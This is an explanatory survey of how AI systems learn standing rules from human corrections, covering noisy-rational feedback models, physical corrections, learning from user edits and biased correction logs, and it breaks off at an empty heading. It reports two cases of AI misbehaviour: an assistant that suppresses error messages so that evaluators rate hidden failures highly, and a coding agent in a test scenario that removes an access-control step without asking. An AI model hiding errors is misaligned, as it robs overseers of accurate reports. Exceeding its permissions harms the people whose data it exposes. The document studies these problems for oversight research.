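# How AI systems infer intended rules from human corrections, and when the rules they learn track proxies

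## Corrections, standing rules and proxies

People correct AI systems by rejecting an action, rewriting a text, overriding a decision or saying what went wrong. Many systems now keep these corrections and use them to decide later cases without further input from the person, who may not be watching. The system has to infer a general rule from a few corrections, and that rule may differ from the one the person had in mind.

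Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, give a household example. A robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table where someone is working. The person says, "Not there." The household's rule, which the robot hasn't been told, is to keep drinks away from the laptop. But a rule to keep drinks away from the table's edge would explain the objection equally well. The person gives no reason and doesn't say whether the clear space in the middle of the table would be acceptable. By the next delivery, the laptop has moved to the middle. The old spot is now acceptable under the laptop rule but still forbidden under the edge rule. A robot that had learned the edge rule would avoid that spot and might well put the glass in the middle, right next to the laptop.

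A *correction* is any human response that marks an output as wrong or changes it, such as the words "Not there", an edit, an override or a wordless rejection. The *correction log* records the system's outputs, the situations in which it produced them, and whether and how people corrected them. After the first delivery, the robot's log has one entry. A *standing rule* is a learned requirement or preference that the system applies to later cases without being told again.

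The *intended rule* is the rule the person would endorse for all relevant cases. The person need not have stated it, and often has not. Someone who objects to an open glass beside a laptop may never have considered a bottle with a screw cap, and would have to think before answering. The definition therefore depends on what the person would say about cases they have not yet encountered, which is harder to observe than what they have said.

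A *proxy* is a measurable feature or rule that agrees with the intended rule on the logged cases but differs from it on others. Distance from the edge is a proxy here only because this household cares about the laptop. In a home with a toddler who pulls things off tables, the edge rule might be the intended one and distance from the laptop the proxy, and the log would look the same. A *discriminating case* is a situation in which the intended rule and a proxy give different answers, such as the one created by moving the laptop.

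The *reach* of a correction is the set of later situations in which it changes what the system does. Zhang and colleagues point out that every learner sets a reach, even if it does not represent reach explicitly. The robot repeats the mistake as soon as the scene changes if the reach is too short, and refuses acceptable placements if it is too long. This second error, applying a correction in situations where the person did not mean it to apply, is called *overgeneralisation*.

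### Where a learned rule is kept

An AI system can store a learned rule in a model's weights, in written text that the system reads, or in a memory of past cases. Where the rule is stored affects how easily people can later inspect or remove it.

Corrections can change a system's own weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network. They can also first train a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from human judgments to score outputs. Those scores then guide or train the system that does the work. Engineers build reward models because no person can rate every attempt a system makes in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour, recorded which clip they preferred, and fitted a neural network to predict those choices.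 If two clips have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. A wider gap makes the prediction more confident, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. Weights contain no sentence that states the learned rule, so people inspect the rule by feeding in test cases and looking at the outputs or scores. To undo the rule, they restore an earlier copy of the weights or train again on changed data. If another system has already trained on a reward model's scores, deleting the reward model does not undo what that system learned.

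Written text is much easier to examine. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for coding agents that turns a user's objection into a written rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions, without changing the underlying model. A person can read such a rule and undo it by editing or deleting it. Teams that put their rules under version control, as *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) proposes, can also go back to an earlier set. But the text does not determine how the model will act on it. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic warns that the model treats stored instructions as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and advises users to write instructions concrete enough to verify.

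A memory of past cases need not contain a general rule. It stores situations, actions and verdicts, and the system looks in it for the cases that most resemble a new one. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives an example from database queries, where an automatic evaluator, not a person, supplies the corrections. A query meant to find people aged at least 18 wrongly selects only those above 18. The system saves the mistake, the repair, the results of the check and a condition that the repair be reused only when the boundary value belongs in the answer. A later query for ages strictly above 18 should then keep its original comparison. A person can inspect this kind of memory by opening the records that the system retrieved for a decision, and can undo a lesson by deleting its record. If records have no condition for reuse, which new cases each one affects depends on how the system measures resemblance,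 and that measure may be stored in a network's weights, where a person cannot see it directly.

### From Instructo-Soar to written memories

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a program that learned standing rules while it worked. It controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet, and it built general procedures from an instructor's commands in English. It did not at first know how to pick up a red block, so it asked the instructor and memorised the steps. When the instructor said the task was finished, the program guessed the goal of "pick up" with a crude heuristic that counted everything that had changed since the start. The guessed goal therefore included both the gripper holding the block in the air and the robot standing at the yellow table. Before storing the guess, the program showed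 it to the instructor, who could remove the table. The program also showed the instructor its list of conditions after it was told to push the red button to turn on the light. That list left out the button's colour, and the instructor had to add it.

The program stored one kind of rule without asking for confirmation. If the instructor ruled out grasping green blocks, the program asked why. If the instructor answered only "Trust me", it inferred that holding a green block is a state to avoid, and Huffman and Laird thought this inference too conservative to need confirmation. If the instructor explained that green blocks are explosive, the program learned a more useful rule. It then avoided grasping anything recorded as explosive, including blue blocks if somebody later mentioned that those explode too. But Instructo-Soar could only fill gaps in its knowledge. Correcting wrong knowledge was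 still a planned extension, so the instructor's best chance to correct a rule came before the program stored it.

Reward learning used human feedback without a conversation. Christiano and colleagues built on several earlier systems that learned from ratings and rankings. They wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Contractors picked the better of two clips. A comparison gives less information than a correction, because the better clip may still be bad. Contractors kept comparing clips while the agent trained, so later judgments could correct what the agent had learned from earlier ones. But no contractor confirmed a rule, because the network never produced one in words.

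Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applied the method to language models and became widely known through ChatGPT. In the basic recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says developers must restrain the optimisation for this reason.

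In 2025 and 2026, language-model agents again began to learn rules that people can read. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) presents PROSE, a method that infers descriptions of a user's taste from the user's own texts. It splits each description into components and has a language model check each one against earlier samples, to drop those that it inferred wrongly or that fit a single text too closely. Coding tools soon did something similar with corrections. In April 2026, Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced that Bugbot, the company's automatic code reviewer, would turn developers' reactions and replies, along with human reviewers' comments, into rules for later reviews. According to Cursor's own account, Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, more than 110,000 code repositories had enabled the feature, and it had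 generated more than 44,000 rules. Claude Code also saves notes on users' corrections as plain text files on the user's machine, by default in local sessions.

In Huffman and Laird's Instructo-Soar, confirmation came before storage, but Bugbot and Claude Code leave review until afterwards. Bugbot promotes a candidate rule to active use once enough signal has accumulated. Claude Code writes its notes during the session and displays a short message that it has saved them. People can edit or delete the result in both tools, but somebody has to remember to check it.

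### Unfollowed rules, wrong breadth and proxies

A system that repeats a mistake after being corrected may have learned the right rule but failed to act on it. For example, the robot might store "keep drinks away from the laptop" and still set the next glass beside the laptop, because its camera missed the laptop or because the rule dropped out of its plan halfway through. Zhou and colleagues use the term "access–compliance gap" for the difference between having a preference available and following it. They describe agents that repeat a user's rule in their own plan and then break it in the finished work. Rewriting the rule is unlikely to fix this, but a check at the moment of action may. For steps that must happen every time, Anthropic tells users to write a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

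A rule has the wrong breadth when it concerns the right thing but covers too few or too many cases. "No glasses beside this laptop on this table" is too narrow if the household owns a second laptop. "Nothing beside the laptop" is too broad because it also stops the robot from putting the mouse there. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a more serious overgeneralisation in a test scenario. A coding agent had kept a note from an earlier job, which was to delete a scratch file. With that note in memory, it removed an access-control step without asking, which let every reader on the account open a set of safeguarding case files.

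A proxy concerns the wrong thing altogether. The household could widen or shrink the forbidden strip along the table's edge, and the robot would still have no rule about laptops. Huffman and Laird give another example, in which an instructor teaches a robot to block open an office door and tells it to pick up a red block. The object is red and it is a block, but it holds the door because of its weight. A robot that remembered "red block" would pass over a heavy grey box, and might choose a red block too light to hold the door.

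Actual errors do not always fit a single category. When Huffman and Laird removed part of Instructo-Soar's background knowledge, the program had to guess at its rules for picking things up, and it arrived at a rule about blocks. The property that mattered was being small enough for the gripper. They describe the rule as both too specific, since it left out small objects that are not blocks, and too general, since it let in large blocks. One could just as well call "block" a proxy for "small object". Widening or narrowing the rule does not fix it unless the new rule takes size into account.

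A learner can infer the right property only if that property is in its *hypothesis space*, the set of rules or preferences it can represent and choose among. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who physically guides a robot arm to keep cups closer to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about doesn't include distance to the table. A standard learner therefore takes the push as evidence for preferences that are on the list, and further pushes don't teach it that distance to the table matters. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot also estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the push, so that it can detect when none of them does. They acknowledge that the robot may miss the problem if its existing preferences explain the push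 fairly well and it attributes the rest to imprecise movement by the person. This risk grows as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive.

A delivery robot that can measure the distance to the table's edge but has no category for laptops may settle on a rule about the edge, however often the household objects. The robot needs a laptop category to represent the household's rule about laptops, but having one doesn't guarantee that it will learn that rule. After a single "Not there", the laptop rule, the edge rule and every other rule in its hypothesis space that forbids that spot remain candidates.

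## How a correction becomes evidence about what a person wants

To choose between the rules that would explain "Not there", the robot needs to assume how this person would probably correct it if they cared about the laptop, and how they would correct it if they cared about the edge. It can then work backwards from the correction to the rule.

The usual assumption is that people are *noisily rational*. They tend to choose what is best by their own standards but sometimes slip, and they make expensive slips less often than cheap ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this formula:

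P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left side is the probability that the person gives the correction c. C is the set of options open to the person, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The reward function r, which the robot is learning, assigns each possible robot behaviour a number for how much the person likes it. A correction may be only a word, so the grounding function ψ translates each option into a behaviour that r can score. The exponential function, exp, keeps every probability positive and makes better options disproportionately likely.

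The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, the person chooses at random and a correction carries no information. If β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option, so one correction rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. With only two options, the formula becomes the model that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of video clips. In that model, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when β times the difference in reward is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

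The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each reward function before the correction by the probability of the correction under that function, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Psychologists and economists have used this formula widely. Jeon and colleagues also derive it by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option and adding as few further assumptions as possible about how they choose. But the formula has no term for habit, haste or a mistaken idea of what the robot can do.

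### The glass example in numbers

For plain yes/no verdicts, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler version in which each candidate rule either allows or forbids a placement. A verdict has a probability of 0.95 under a rule it agrees with and 0.05 under a rule it contradicts. The formula above gives the same 5% error rate when there are two options and β times the difference in reward is about 2.9.

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the laptop rule and the edge rule. The glass stands beside the laptop and near the edge, so both rules forbid the spot. The objection has a probability of 0.95 under each rule, so the robot stays at 50/50. The objection counts against rules that allow the spot. If the robot had started with a third, equally likely rule that drinks may go anywhere, the probability of that rule would have dropped from 33% to under 3%.

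Now suppose the person also moves the glass to a spot away from the laptop but still near the edge. Zhang and colleagues' robot receives only verdicts, so the move has to count as a "yes" to the new spot. That "yes" has a probability of 0.95 under the laptop rule and 0.05 under the edge rule, which favors the laptop rule by 19 to 1. The laptop rule's probability rises to 95% if the two rules started out equally likely, but only to 83% if the edge rule started out four times as likely.

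A corrected output does not always help this much. If the person had moved the glass to the clear middle of the table, both rules would have allowed the new spot, and the robot would still have given each rule a 50% probability.

The system could end up even further from the truth if it treats the move as a choice among all the places the person could have put the glass. Suppose the table has ten spots, of which the laptop rule allows eight and the edge rule four. Someone following the edge rule would be more likely to choose the middle, because they would have fewer acceptable spots to choose from. With the same error weights, a move to the middle gives the edge rule a 65% probability, even though the household meant the laptop rule. The move to the other spot near the edge would still favour the laptop rule, but by about 10 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

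The person in this example may never have considered all ten spots. They may have put the glass in the middle because it was within reach. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can be wrong about a set of options it never observes, which may make its estimate of the reward less accurate.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues use the same formula for many kinds of feedback. For each kind, an engineer has to decide what the person could have done instead and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to.

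| Feedback | Options open to the person | Behaviour that the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The one the person picked |
| Push on a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | If pressed, the plan up to that moment and then standing still |
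| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Approving or disapproving | If approving, what the robot did; if disapproving, what the person had expected it to do |

A correction is evidence about what a person wants because the person had other options. Someone who presses a robot's off switch, for example, could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that they preferred it standing still to whatever it was about to do. Pressing the switch therefore stops the robot and also gives it evidence about later cases.

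A bare "no" corresponds to the last row. It means the person would have preferred what they expected, and the robot has to guess what that was.

An engineer can also interpret the same push in two ways. One is to assume that the person chose the best of all possible pushes, so the new path is close to what they want. The other is to assume that they chose only between the old path and the new one, so the new path is better but may still be poor. The robot learns more from each push under the first assumption, but is also misled more if the person stopped before finishing the correction.

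### A bare "no", a partial correction and an explanation

Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, measured how much the content of a spoken correction helps an agent learn. Their motivating example is a table-wiping robot that should wipe away marker quickly and firmly, but almonds slowly and gently so they don't scatter across the room. The experiment replaced the substances with coloured shapes and the wiping with a choice of speed, energy and direction. A simulated teacher that knew the rules and always told the truth answered "yes" or corrected the agent.

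A full correction named both the situation and the manner, as in "no, when you see red squares do it gently". A partial one named only the manner, as in "no, do it quickly". If the object was a red square, three rules could explain the partial correction: do it quickly for red things, for squares, or only for red squares. The agent treated all three as possible until it had more evidence. If it then handled another red object slowly and the teacher said "yes", the rule about red things became less likely.

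The experiments compared this agent, which used the teacher's whole sentence, with one that used only the "yes" or "no" in each reply. When the teacher always explained in full, the average regret (the number of situations in which the agent acted wrongly) was 5 for the first agent and 10 for the second. When the teacher explained half of the rules only partially, it was 11 and 16. The two experiments used different rules, so the rise from 5 to 11 does not measure the effect of the partial explanations.

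The "yes"/"no" agent also tied each lesson to the exact colour it had just seen and did not represent "red" as a range of shades. Some of its extra mistakes may come from this cruder way of learning rather than from the missing words.

Approval also mattered. The agent that used whole sentences but learned nothing from "yes" had a regret of 7 with full corrections and 13 with partial ones. "No, gently" gave the agent an example of what was not gentle, but it needed a "yes" to learn what was. A log that contains only objections lacks the evidence that approval provides.

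Appelgren and Lascarides did not include a teacher who performed the action correctly, so their results do not compare a corrected output with an explanation. In the glass example, an explanation has a clear advantage because "Not there, it could spill on the laptop" identifies the laptop rule wherever the person then puts the glass. But the robot must know what a laptop is. Appelgren and Lascarides had to ensure that every colour a partial correction depended on was also named in a full correction, because their agent could not otherwise have learned that the colour existed.

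### Learning from a push

Robots that work beside people have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the person pushes and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that the push is information about how the robot should do its task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of this work and of a 2018 refinement.

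The robot scores a path by its *features*, such as closeness to the table or the angle of the cup. Each feature has a weight, and the robot does not know which weights the person would choose. When the person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path through the new position and assumes that the person prefers the bent path. It then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

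Here α sets the size of the step. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up. The robot then replans the whole movement, so one push near the first table can also make the robot carry the cup lower over a second table the person never pointed out.

This update approximates an exact method, which would keep a probability for every possible set of weights but would be too slow for an arm in motion. Losey and colleagues keep only the most probable set, so the robot loses track of ambiguity. After "Not there", it may put some weight on the laptop and some on the edge, with no record that either alone would have explained the correction. Full probabilities would be split 50/50 between the two explanations, and the robot could use that split to detect that a question would help.

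Ten people tried the method on a robot arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. They also rated it more understanding and collaborative, but no more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". The researchers chose the right behaviour for each task and showed it to participants beforehand, so the study tested whether people could convey a preference they had been given, not whether the robot could discover their own.

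People rarely change only one thing when they push a jointed arm. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the update above then changes the weights for both height and tilt. Bajcsy and colleagues' 2018 refinement assumes that the person means to correct one feature at a time, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, the robot needed correcting at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when it updated all the weights.

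The results with twelve real participants were less clear. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the one-feature method learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature method, but the researchers had told them which method the robot was using, which may have affected their answers. The method made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

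The feature that a correction changes most may not be the one the person had in mind. If someone moves a glass from beside a laptop to the far middle of the table, the glass's distance from the edge may change more than its distance from the laptop. A robot that updates only on the feature that changed most would then learn to keep the glass away from the edge, even though the person was protecting the laptop.

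### When no available rule explains the push

Updating fewer weights does not help if the right feature is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. Her push also lowers the arm, and because the robot measures height but not distance from people, it learns to move closer to the table.

Updating by Bayes' rule can hide the fact that a correction fits none of the rules a robot can represent. Suppose all of those rules allow a placement, but the person says "no", an answer with a probability of 0.05 under each rule. After rescaling, the robot's probabilities for the rules are exactly what they were before. They no longer show that the objection was improbable under every rule, which was the only sign of trouble.

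Bobu and colleagues look for that sign in the effort of the push. They assume that people who want to change a feature do it without wasting energy. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the push it received. Its estimate of β is

β ≈ k ÷ (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u₀‖²))

where u is the actual push, u₀ is the smallest sufficient one, ‖u‖² measures effort, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes it straight down, so the two efforts nearly match and β comes out high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and happens to lower the arm has wasted a lot of effort if lowering it was the aim. The estimate of β is then low, and the robot concludes that the push was probably about something else and changes its weights less.

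They tested this with twelve people. When the robot lacked the feature that participants were correcting, the cautious method brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted than the ordinary update did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. However, the robot did not learn anything about the missing feature from the cautious method. Bobu and colleagues extended the approach to demonstrations in 2020.

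Later work has combined several kinds of feedback and changed the features themselves. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that earlier methods for combining feedback needed either advance information about the person's tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best movement. Both are awkward to use while someone is holding the robot's arm. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Lee and colleagues in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after each spoken correction. Such a robot could in principle add "laptop" to its list when someone tells it about the laptop.

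### One text edit as three training signals

When a user rewrites a draft, the log usually contains the request, the assistant's draft and the user's version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can train a model on this one record in three ways.

When a user edits a model's draft, developers can treat the edit as a preference pair, in which the user's version is better than the draft. They can also use the user's version as a supervised target and train the model to produce it whenever it gets the same request. Or they can measure how much the user changed and try to minimise that amount.

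Suppose a user changes "Hi" to "Dear Dr Ahmed" in a hundred-word email and sends it. If the system uses the edited email as a training target, it treats the whole email as a model answer, including the ninety-nine words that the user may only have skimmed. If it uses the two versions as a preference pair, it learns only that the edited email is better than the draft. If it uses the size of the edit as a cost, it learns that the draft was nearly right but not what was wrong with it. An unedited draft has a cost of zero, whether the user liked it or never read it.

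Misra and colleagues prove results about all three methods. For supervised and preference training, they rely on an assumption that resembles noisily rational choice, which they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) ÷ q(y | x, y′) = π(y′ | x) ÷ π(y | x)

In this equation, x is the request, and y and y′ are two texts. The left side compares how likely the user is to edit y into y′ with how likely they are to do the reverse. The right side compares how likely an ideal assistant π would be to write each text. If the ideal assistant is four times as likely to write the formal email as the casual one, users must be four times as likely to edit the casual email into the formal one as to do the reverse. A user's preference between the two texts therefore follows the two-option formula, with the expected amount of editing as a negative reward.

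The results for the same two methods also assume that the user has at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible text. All three results assume that the model can represent the ideal assistant, which is the equivalent, for text, of having the right rule in the hypothesis space.

Under these assumptions, supervised training works well if users edit thoroughly. If they fix only part of each draft, the model learns to write half-fixed drafts, and more data of the same kind does not correct this. Preference training avoids the problem because a half-fixed draft is better than the original, but it needs logged texts that cover enough of what the trained model might write. Learning the cost and then training the model to minimise it is the most efficient method if the cost follows a simple pattern and the original assistant already produces good texts reasonably often.

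Misra and colleagues tested supervised and preference training on email writing and summarisation, but did not run the cost method because it was hard to implement. Language models simulated the users. A "strong" user corrected every violation of a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative", while a "weak" user corrected only some. The researchers also tried two ways of combining the training methods. An early ensemble trains one model on the supervised and preference objectives together. A late ensemble trains several models and then learns during use which one's output needs the least editing.

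The table shows the average amount of editing Misra and colleagues measured at test time, relative to response length. Lower values are better. The columns show who produced the training edits; the test user was always strong.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
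| Supervised target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Supervised training did worse with partial edits, as the theory predicts. On summaries, a model trained on strong users' edits needed little more than half as much editing as the untrained model, while one trained on weak users' edits needed almost as much. Preference training was the best method for emails, where it hardly mattered who had made the edits. But on summaries, preference training on strong users' edits did worse than no training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

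Misra and colleagues emphasise that the late ensemble had the smallest worst-case gap, but its lead over the early ensemble was tiny (0.159 against 0.161, with a variation of 0.04 between runs). The late ensemble was not the best method in any of the four settings. It cannot be expected to beat a model that is always best, because it uses some of its turns to try the others. The results give good reason to use edits in more than one way, but little reason to prefer the late ensemble to the early one. They also depend on artificial users with fixed preferences, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

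### Whether people correct as the model supposes

Much of this evidence comes from people or programs that were given a goal in advance. Appelgren and Lascarides' teacher never made a mistake, Misra and colleagues' users followed a written list, and the people who pushed robot arms had already seen the right path. Someone correcting an assistant at home also considers other things, including what they think the assistant can do.

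In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied how a person's opinion of an agent's ability affects the choices they make for it. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a poor one. A person who chooses the inland road may like speed as much as anyone but not trust the car.

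Their preference model keeps the exponential formula but replaces the sum of the rewards in the clip with the sum of each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. To judge this, people have to imagine how the agent will drive afterwards, and what they imagine may differ from how the agent drives after training.

In a small simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs, researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated labeller believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 if the labeller believed this and 3.47 if the labeller believed half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, its average return was −7.36 if the labeller believed this and −8.45 if the labeller believed it never moved at random. Correct beliefs led to the best returns at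 three of the four noise levels. When a tenth of the moves were random, the agent did better if the labeller believed none were.

The researchers then recruited people to compare pairs of driving videos. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Each group had 46 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious videos more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so it shows that beliefs can shift preferences, but not by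 how much in ordinary feedback.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they give feedback. Their participants chose between videos rather than correcting anything, but the same confusion could arise at the table. Someone may say "Not there" because they expect the robot's arm to knock the glass off the edge as it withdraws. If the robot takes this as evidence about where drinks belong, it will keep avoiding the edge even after an engineer fixes the arm.

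## Which mistakes get corrected and which never reach the log

A correction log can mislead a system even if every correction in it is right. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a factual error, another 100 have a tone problem, and the other 800 are fine. Reviewers catch 20% of the factual errors, which they would have to look up, and 80% of the tone problems, which they can spot on a first reading. The log then contains 20 factual corrections and 80 tone corrections, all justified.

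A learner that treats silence as approval will conclude that 80% of factual errors are acceptable. It will also favour replacing a fault of tone with a factual error, because that raises an output's estimated chance of approval from 20% to 80%. More reviews of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in these wrong estimates. On average, the assumption looks sound, because 800 of the 900 uncorrected outputs are fine.

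### Mistakes that people do not notice

Whether people correct a mistake depends on more than how bad it is. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded when eight people took over from a simulated robot during three manipulation tasks. People took over when the robot had stalled or lost progress over the preceding steps. Earlier models of such supervisors often assumed that people react to a single poor action, but the robot's actions were about equally good, compared with the best ones available, whether or not people stepped in. A poor action that doesn't visibly hold up the task may therefore go uncorrected.

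*Q-OIL* is a small pilot, but *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) builds on a similar observation, that people tend to intervene when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task and hand back control once it is through. A log of these takeovers has many entries about the bottlenecks and few about the rest of the task.

The usual fix is a random audit, in which someone thoroughly checks a random sample of outputs, whether or not anybody complained about them. In the example above, an auditor who checks 90 of the 900 uncorrected outputs can expect to find about eight factual errors and two faults of tone. Multiplying by ten gives the true totals of 80 and 20. With a sample this small, the estimate for factual errors could easily fall between 30 and 130, and halving that range would take about 280 checks. Reviewers missed these errors because finding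 them takes time, and audits are slow for the same reason. At a quarter of an hour each, even 90 checks take more than 22 hours.

### Work that the evaluator cannot see

Closer attention does not help if the evidence never reaches the reviewer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log of its commands. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log then contains nothing about one of the programs, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. A user who assumes nothing failed will rate this log above one that shows an error, so training on those ratings rewards hiding errors.

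People in Dandekar and colleagues' experiment misjudged what an agent was able to do, whereas here the user misjudges what it did. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators consider everything the system might have done to produce what they saw, and average the value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Standard RLHF ignores the gap between this estimate and the true value, and trains a system to maximise the estimate.

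Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases in which the same behaviour always looks the same to the evaluator. Suppose RLHF arrives at behaviour that is best by the evaluator's estimate but not in fact. Compared with truly best behaviour that RLHF would have passed over, it must show at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the system by more, on average, and the system looks better as a result.
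- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the system by less, but the system does worse in fact. An example is an assistant that prints a long log the user doesn't want, to prove that it installed the program.

One fix is to tell the learner what the evaluator could see and would have believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with a simulated evaluator. Standard training chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. In the remaining case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the learner could not tell from the feedback how much the user minded the suppression. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted an ambiguity there too. They also gave the method the evaluator's exact beliefs, which no real system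 has.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make this requirement more realistic. They suppose that people form beliefs about a few features of what happened rather than every detail. In their example, a simulated robot hand hovers in front of a ball and seems on video to be holding it. If the learner knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can credit the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré work out when such a model of a person's beliefs is enough to recover what the person values, and suggest building it from large pretrained models, but they report no experiments. Lang and colleagues also mention a simpler option, mixing cheap judgments based on a partial view with expensive ones based on a full view. This amounts to an audit in which the auditor gets better access as well as more time.

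### What silence is worth

A person who leaves a system alone may be satisfied, tired or looking at something else. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should still learn from the times when nobody intervenes. Their method labels a car's actions "good enough" while the expert leaves it alone, except in the last stretch before a takeover, which it labels as bad. It also teaches the car to copy what the expert does during the takeover.

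Spencer and colleagues found that a physical one-tenth-scale car steered more smoothly when it learned from the times the expert didn't intervene as well as from takeovers. With takeovers alone, the car needed fewer expert samples to take a right turn without crashing (223 against 311), but it then weaved from side to side because most of its examples were sharp recovery moves. Its steering scored 0.0217 on their measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the car that learned from both and 0.0114 for the human driver.

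However, the method relies on an alert expert, and this one was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In simulation, an expert who rarely intervened gave the car too little to learn from. One who intervened too readily had to supply more examples, because the car never got into enough different kinds of trouble. When nobody intervened, two earlier methods used the robot's own actions as training targets. *MILE* (2025) is more cautious and uses a model of when people intervene to work out how probable each action is.

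The strength of silence as evidence depends heavily on how often the person was watching. Suppose the household robot puts a glass down and nobody objects. If the person always watches, silence is as informative as a "yes", which at a 5% error rate favours a rule that allows the spot over one that forbids it by 19 to 1. If the person watches only a fifth of the time, the probability of silence is 0.99 under the first rule and 0.81 under the second, so the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1. Ten deliveries without an objection would raise the odds to roughly 7 to 1, but only if the person had an independent one-in-five chance of watching each time. If the person was out of the house all day, the ten silences are not evidence for either rule.

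A system can reduce this uncertainty by recording whether the person opened the draft or was in the room, though this reduces their privacy. It can also ask for an explicit "yes", but having to approve everything soon gives people another reason to stop paying attention.

### Feedback in everyday chats

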